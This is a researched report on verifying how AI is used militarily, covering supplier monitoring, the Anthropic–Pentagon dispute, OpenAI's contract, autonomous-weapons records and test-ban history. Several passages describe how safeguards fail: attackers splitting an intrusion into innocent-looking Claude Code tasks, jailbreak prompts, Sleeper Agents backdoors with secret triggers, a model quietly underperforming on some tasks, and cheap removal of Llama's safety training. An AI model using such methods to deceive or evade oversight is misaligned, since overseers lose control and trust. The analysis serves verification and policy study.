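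A coverage claim should therefore state a size. Satellite images, power data and import records can support or disprove "There is no undeclared site with more than 10,000 chips", but not "No other system selects targets", because such a system could fit in a cupboard. An operator could also try to hide 10,000 chips by dividing them among 100 buildings that each draw about 100 kilowatts. That would hamper most large training runs but hardly affect inference.

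Counting chips is of limited help if a single server can do forbidden work. Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips and its neighbour can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 10,000 would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. To rule out even one such server, the neighbour would have to account for all but seven of the country's chips, including broken and resold ones.

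## Can an AI supplier tell how its customer uses the system?

A forbidden use that needs only one server is almost impossible to detect from outside. But if a company supplies the model, every request may pass through the supplier's computers. How much the supplier can see depends on where the model runs and who runs it.

Suppose a supplier lets an army use its model on three conditions. The model must not select targets, only the supply command may use it, and nobody may pass its answers to the artillery. The table shows what the supplier can do about each condition in four arrangements:

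| Where the model runs | No target selection | Supply command only | No passing on of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own online service | Enforce, with errors | Enforce for accounts, but not for whoever is at the keyboard | Only write down |
| A cloud service with the supplier's safety software | Enforce or detect, as far as the contract allows | Detect, if the supplier can see the accounts | Only write down |
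| An isolated classified network that others run | Enforce only through training before delivery | Only write down | Only write down |
| Anywhere, from published weights | Only write down, since users can undo the training | Only write down | Only write down |

The last column is the same throughout because no supplier can follow an answer after someone has read it.

### What suppliers learn from their own services

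On its own service, a supplier can use classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested some with 10,000 prompts designed to trick Claude into giving dangerous information. Without the classifiers, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded; with them, 4.4 per cent did. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. On ChatGPT, whose users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, the same increase would mean about 9.5 million more refusals a day.

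These classifiers looked for information that is dangerous in itself. They would have passed the interior ministry's five requests about the demonstrators, each of which looked like office work. But a supplier that keeps records can also look for patterns across many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had pretended to work for a security firm and had split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. (Some outside specialists complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.)

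Customers may not want a supplier's staff to read their conversations, so some companies analyse usage without showing staff the text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Staff see the titles and totals. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, the system recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

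Just over 10 per cent of a million real conversations were about building websites and apps. The system also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

To protect privacy, the software drops groups with too few users, which can hide a small violation. If the minimum were 50 users, a group of ten officers asking about targets would not appear in the totals. Anthropic lets authorised safety staff trace suspicious groups back to accounts, which makes the method more useful for catching violations but less private.

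OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers on about a million conversations, which the researchers did not read. It found that by mid-2025 more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. The study left out business accounts, so it does not cover how companies or governments use the product. A customer can also split a forbidden project between two suppliers so that neither sees the whole pattern.

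### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud company may run the servers but promise not to read what customers keep on them, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. The reporters relied on leaked documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They reported that Azure held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, most of it held in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some sources alleged that the calls had helped the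 military choose bombing targets. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off certain storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

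Business records can show how much of each service a customer buys. A large storage bill could reflect recorded phone calls, drone video or backups. A large bill for transcription software would narrow the possibilities. But Microsoft could not tell from either bill whose calls were stored or whether anyone had used them to plan an air strike.

Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. The company had therefore found its evidence only after insiders told reporters where to look. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance without being able to stop the unit from continuing elsewhere.

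### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It gets this version through other companies' platforms.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, runs safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, and forbids certain uses in its usage policy. The second layer is much weaker in Claude Gov, where a program gives each request a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon is "a purely contractual limit".

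By January 2026 that policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the company never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale Congress did not imagine when it wrote the existing laws.

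The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces operate within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to the court record, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic also offered contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations.

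The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March he formally designated it under two laws.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with an appeals court in Washington on 22 April, states that once the Pentagon deploys Claude on its classified networks, the company has no access to the model. Anthropic can't see how anyone uses the model and has no technical means to change it or switch it off. A deployed model is a fixed file, so to update it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use.

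The Pentagon filed a declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic answered that its engineers could access a deployed model only if the Pentagon granted them access and supervised them.

The brief was meant to show that Anthropic could not interfere with military operations, but it also means the company could not have detected a breach of the two restrictions it was defending. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, the restrictions had not affected a single government mission. On the classified networks, it could know this only from what others told it.

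The restrictions may still have been useful, but their effect depended on people inside the Pentagon. Like other written rules, they could give an officer or a military lawyer a reason to refuse an order, and they would give Anthropic grounds to end the contract if news of a breach leaked.

### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". The paper also sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

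OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses these lines. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. Employees with security clearance work with the military.

This should give OpenAI a much better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had on the isolated networks. If every request passes through OpenAI's classifiers, the company has something to check, and the military can't run an unfiltered copy by itself. But the published contract language is narrower than the red lines, and much of it depends on facts that a classifier doesn't see:

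| Red line | Published contract language, in summary | What a classifier would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, consistent with applicable laws | Whose data these are, and what the user intends |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | What the system's output controls, and what the rules require |
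| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same rules require a human to approve them | Whether a human approved the decision |

Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a table of phone locations to a list of names. The classifier may not be able to determine whether the people are American, or whether the analyst is looking for them or removing them from the data as the law requires. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask, but whether they would get an answer depends on rights that OpenAI has not published.

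On 2 March OpenAI added language that explicitly bans deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from companies. This closed a possible gap, because American agencies can buy data that they might need a warrant to collect themselves. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That limit is easier to check because OpenAI may be able to see which organisations have accounts, although another office could send requests on an agency's behalf.

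OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if they change later. The published extracts don't clearly establish this. They give the date of the current directive on autonomous weapons, but the ban refers only to "Department policy". Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a University of Oxford expert comment, that the directive is internal policy rather than a statute. The Pentagon could therefore rewrite it, and only the full contract could show whether the old version would still apply.

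A use could also be lawful and still cross one of OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software, while the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. The published text doesn't establish who would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful request. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

Rosen notes that the full contract is not public. OpenAI's account leaves out how often the classifiers make mistakes, which logs its staff can read, and whether those staff may report a suspected breach to colleagues who lack clearance. The claim to "independently verify" is therefore plausible for plainly forbidden requests but unproven for the contract as a whole. The public would also have to rely on the word of OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

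OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised each other's approach. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which fits what Anthropic told the courts about Claude Gov. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His criticism is harder to assess without the contract and the classifiers' results. On the published evidence, Anthropic's prohibitions were firmer than OpenAI's, which leave more room for interpretation, but Anthropic had no way to check compliance and OpenAI has some.

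### Two courts and a black box

The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that a supplier might build hidden limits into a model. In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael warned that the military would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors. Government lawyers later argued that even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it could have secretly altered a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

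On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on most of the claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation before her court rested on a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin held that the law concerns covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

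The appeals court in Washington considered the designation under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

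On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate the model's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that this law doesn't require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

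Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

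The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic can shape a model before delivery even if it cannot access or change it afterward. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions, which concerned a different law.

### How would a customer find a hidden limit?

Some limits are easy to notice. A tester who suspects a ban on a subject can ask the system about it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

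A model that answers every question but does slightly worse on some is harder to notice. If an honest model produced a good convoy plan 90 per cent of the time and a manipulated one 88 per cent, a tester would need to give each model about 3,800 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also need an honest model for comparison.

Testing could entirely miss a limit that depends on a secret trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A trigger made of a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need over 300 years to try them all.

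Anthropic's researchers later found that they could predict the bad behaviour almost perfectly from the model's internal numerical values. But they had planted the behaviour themselves and had full access to the model, so it is uncertain whether the method would find a trigger that someone else had tried to hide.

In the San Francisco case, the Pentagon offered no evidence that its tests before deployment were inadequate. The research suggests that the Pentagon might have found some. But the research applies equally to every supplier, so it supports caution about all AI models better than it supports singling out Anthropic. To single out Anthropic, the government also needed a reason to think the company was more likely than others to hide a limit. Lin found no such reason in the record, but the Washington majority found enough reason in the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into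 its models.

The supplier's and the customer's verification goals also conflict. A supplier that runs the classifiers can enforce its limits, but it can also interrupt the customer's work. OpenAI's cloud arrangement probably gives it more power to do this than Anthropic had on the classified networks. The Pentagon presumably accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses. An attested filter that neither side could change alone would reduce the conflict, but it would not show what limits were trained into the model.

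### Published weights

A customer that downloads published weights is in a much stronger position. It can study the model for as long as it likes, retrain it and run it without the supplier knowing or being able to shut it down. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Retraining may still leave a secret trigger in the model.

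The supplier's restrictions then exist only in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

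Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no logs, no account to close and no way to recall the weights. The evidence came from a paper the researchers had published themselves, and Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was or whether the army had put it into service. A few days later Meta announced it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for military work.

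## How could a state show that humans control its AI-enabled weapons?

When an army runs AI on its own weapons, no supplier monitors how it uses the AI. The army also has stronger reasons to refuse inspection by rivals than one that uses AI to plan convoys, because a drone or missile that foreign inspectors have examined is easier to jam, deceive or copy. Several governments have nevertheless promised that humans will stay in control of such weapons.

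### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly stated that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed in 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks quotes it.

The 2024 wording is narrower than the 2022 statement, which also covers the information behind the decision. Suppose an AI warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has eight minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch knowing only what the system reported, a human has still made the decision, but acting on a warning that nobody had checked would seem to break the 2022 statement.

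China's account of the September 2026 summit says that "AI must be kept under human control" but doesn't mention weapons. The passages of the American account that War on the Rocks quotes contain no such statement. Neither these promises nor the broader one about military decisions that followed in November came with any means of verification.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need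 an Overhaul*, that phrase has no agreed definition and doesn't require constant control by an operator. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported when it was reissued in 2023. Under the 2012 version, anyone proposing an autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials or an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers.

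In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September. No new version seems to have appeared by 2 December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

### Why watching the weapon doesn't help

The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. The Altius, made by the American arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security describes the Altius as a weapon that could operate autonomously but that its users reportedly operate semi-autonomously. Satellite images of an attack would look the same whether or not an operator had approved it.

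Radio signals can't prove whether a human controls a weapon. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without any link to an operator. That June, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could continue if they lost the signal, but their operators had chosen the targets. An eavesdropper who heard no signal during a drone's final approach could not tell whether a person had chosen its target.

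Even an investigation after the event may be inconclusive. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, where they attacked retreating forces without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously.

Inspectors who read a drone's control software would learn only what was installed that day. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that an army could quickly upload a different version after they left. A ban on all armed drones would avoid this problem, but he points out that about 40 countries already have them and are unlikely to give them up.

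### A sealed record of every attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking human control after an attack. Under the proposed treaty, a person would have to choose each target and order each attack, and an international organisation would check the evidence. Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

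Suppose an operator sees a fuel lorry on a screen and sends a drone to attack it (the times below are invented). The scheme would work like this:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal code, perhaps stored in a physical key. The weapon won't work without the codes.
2. The console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording starts just before the operator selects the lorry.
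3. A "glass box", a device whose design anyone may study, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order, 14:32:06. The army keeps the record itself.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone. That box also notes when the drone fired, 14:32:10, and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
5. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically to copy the hashes and check the boxes. Altmann adds that the organisation could also collect hashes over a secure connection.
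6. Later the organisation asks for the records of a disputed attack, or of some chosen at random, and checks them against the hashes.

Altmann expects the army to hand over records once they no longer affect the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it. The recorded times also show whether the order came before the shot. If the console's time were 14:32:12, two seconds after the drone fired, the order could not have caused the attack. And if the drone's box holds the console's hash, the drone and console were in contact around the time of the attack.

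That would have helped in Libya, where the dispute is partly about whether the drones had a link to their operators. It doesn't show that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible to verify.

### What a state could still withhold or fabricate

If an army let software choose the targets and an officer was told to press a button whenever a light came on, the record would still show a person giving orders. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to decide without relying on the machine's assessment. Even then, a video of the screen couldn't establish whether the commander considered that information.

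Altmann suggests looking for signs that humans aren't in control, such as reactions too fast for a human and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could direct. If an army with 40 consoles made 600 attacks in a minute, its operators had an average of four seconds for each. But if a treaty let operators choose groups of targets, as the Pentagon's definition does, the same 600 attacks could come from 40 operators who each spent the whole minute choosing one formation of 15 tanks. Just Security points out that it isn't clear what the drones may attack if such a formation scatters before they arrive.

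An army could also fabricate the record before the box seals it, for example by feeding in old video and computer-generated commands, and the hash would still match. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the cameras and cables at each console, which requires much more access than copying hashes.

Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit the target. Altmann would have them send their data to the control station before impact, and the station would store both hashes. Inspectors would then have no separate box to recover from the drone, so the evidence would depend on equipment in one place that the army controls.

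Radio jamming can make human-controlled attacks look suspicious, because the console's hash may never reach the drone if the link fails. Suppose the hash is missing in 30 per cent of human-controlled attacks and in every secretly autonomous one (both figures are invented). A missing hash would lower the estimated chance of human control from 50 per cent to 23 per cent, but an army that made 1,000 attacks, all under human control, would have about 300 with missing hashes. Jamming is also one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can act without a link.

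The simplest way to cheat is to use a drone not registered with the treaty organisation. It would have no glass box, and the attack would leave no record. The other side might expose the cheating if it recovered wreckage and could establish who had launched the drone. An army could also claim that the enemy had destroyed a record, which would sometimes be true.

Altmann's 2024 article addresses some of these problems by adding random selection, remote collection and a procedure for drones that destroy themselves. But eleven years after the original proposal, it leaves the systematic study of cheating to future research, and the glass boxes still needed development and testing.

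The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more pessimistic, calling arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it recommended research into ways to verify it. Altmann warns that governments sometimes use this objection as a pretext. Doubts about verification were prominent when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The National Academies published studies of the technical issues in 2002 and 2012, and the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

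### Checking the weapon itself

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes examining a weapon to see whether any AI in it can control a forbidden function, such as firing. The table lists CSET's methods. The last column is partly an inference from how each method works.

| Method | How it works | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Inspectors read only the software for functions that AI must not control | The weapon and part of its code |
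| Hardware inspection | Inspectors look for AI chips and trace what they control | The opened weapon |
| Tamper protection | A hash of the approved code reveals later changes, and scrambling the code makes it harder to alter | An initial inspection, then a reliable reading of the current code |
| Emission monitoring | A device compares the processor's radiation with the pattern that the approved software produces | A monitor fixed to every weapon |

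Verification zones would protect most of a weapon's secrets, but they may be hard to keep small. Suppose the software that fires a drone's missile contains no AI and is designed to act only on messages from the radio. If the computer that analyses the camera images can put an identical message on the same internal cable, it could fire the missile without a human order. Inspectors would therefore have to examine everything that can send messages on that cable.

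A drone that explodes on impact attacks by steering into its target. An operator flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone of this type, and gave up control only for the final dive. A rule against AI control of the attack would forbid that dive even though a person had chosen the target. If the rule allowed the dive, inspectors would expect to find AI steering the drone and would still have to find out who chooses the target.

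Emission monitoring measures the weak radio waves that a processor gives off, which change with the instructions it runs. The technique is named after Wim van Eck, a Dutch engineer who showed in 1985 that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its emissions, so an army would be fixing a known spying tool to its own weapons. The monitor would also need a new reference pattern after every legitimate software update, and armies update drones often because enemies keep changing their jamming methods. CSET calls for more research into whether its methods are technically viable and practical.

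Harack and colleagues conclude in their Oxford Martin School study that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles. CSET's methods illustrate why, since all of them require outsiders or their equipment to get inside or onto a working weapon.

Keeping the AI off the weapon would make human control somewhat easier to show, and OpenAI's cloud-only condition does this for its own model. But a model in a distant data centre can still choose a target and send the coordinates to the weapon by radio.

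### Are unverified pledges worth anything?

One view is that these pledges are empty, because a government can abandon them without outsiders knowing as soon as autonomy becomes useful. American plans partly support this view. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon had not released the document. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about current practice can be accurate even if the doctrine is right about future systems.

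The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is about building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and doesn't mention human control.

A government may also fail to follow its own rules without intending to deceive anyone. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, according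 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than binding rules. Still, a military can hardly assure others that people will control a system if it doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it.

The opposing view is that the pledges will hold because no government wants to lose control of its weapons. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays can't detect, although none has a system for checking compliance. War on the Rocks argues that neither the United States nor China wants AI to start a war by accident, and says that a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly caused a war between them in the spring of 2026. The Soviet Union reportedly considered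 a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation in the 1980s but chose one that kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, so leaders have a strong reason to keep the decision for themselves. Like the detargeting agreement, the pledge therefore requires them to give up almost nothing, and they would probably behave the same way without it. Their interests might change if they feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond.

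The argument is much weaker for drones. The weapons in the three older bans offered armies little advantage, whereas Altmann expects autonomous weapons to react in seconds or less and to beat opponents who wait for a human to decide. A drone that hits the wrong lorry also does not endanger the government that sent it. Governments also mean different things by control. The White House's June memorandum requires "controllability", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander could do both with a swarm that chooses every target itself.

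A government that wants others to believe its pledge about drones therefore has to offer some evidence, and it could start before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that states deposit the hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a record is genuine. The intermediary or the complaining state should choose which records to open, because the army would pick those that showed careful human control, such as attacks in which an operator had watched the target for ten minutes.

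## How much assurance is enough?

No method of checking an AI system removes all doubt, so a verifier has to decide how much doubt it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As Daley recalls, the Soviets offered three inspections a year on their territory and the Americans asked for seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

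### Three inspections or seven

The only signal from a deep underground nuclear test was ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause. As Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), experts in 1958 accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

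The early estimates relied on a few underground explosions. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero, because they had learned to compare two kinds of waves. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger ones along the surface.

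The negotiators of 1963 did not have this method. American data suggested that 10 to 15 fairly strong seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there were 12, in addition to any secret tests, and inspectors always recognised the site of a bomb test. Visits to three randomly chosen sites would have a 23 per cent chance of finding a single secret test, and visits to seven would have a 54 per cent chance. If the Soviet Union carried out five secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 68 and 96 per cent. Better seismology could reduce the number of unidentified events, but it could not show whether a 23 per cent chance of discovery was enough.

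Both numbers came from bargaining. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Americans had earlier wanted 20 inspections, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events. They lowered their demand to between eight and ten, then to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

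A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials left two meetings believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer, and the two countries and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

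### Adequate or effective?

American verification experts later avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable certainty, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They spoke instead of "adequate" verification and graded their confidence in five steps from very low to high. According to the CIA's *SALT II*, the test for that treaty was whether the United States could detect a secret build-up large enough to matter strategically, and lesser signs that the Soviet Union meant to abandon the limits. The United States did not need to notice every small departure from the text.

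The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective" to "adequate". *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the two words to different military doctrines. People who asked for adequacy believed that when both sides had so many weapons, a few more made no difference. People who asked for effectiveness thought even a small lead was valuable, so they worried about smaller violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* took the second view, arguing that the earlier standard had failed to deter Soviet violations, many of them militarily significant, and giving a new long-range missile as an example.

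A violation that would matter little in one state can be serious in another. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, secret material for another 30 would not transform its position, but material for one or two would matter a great deal in a country that had none. The neighbour of the army with the logistics model might overlook one improper question about a bridge in peacetime, but it could hardly overlook the model being used to choose ten targets just before a war.

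The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied American debates about nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary of her argument, instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, which limit how far reasonable people can disagree. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some exploit real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike.

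Her argument fits the dispute over hiding a nuclear test in a cavern. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Richards and Zavales report that the Americans expected a cavity for a small experiment to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it. Opponents of a test ban could cite Latter's calculation, while supporters could point to how hard the method was to carry out.

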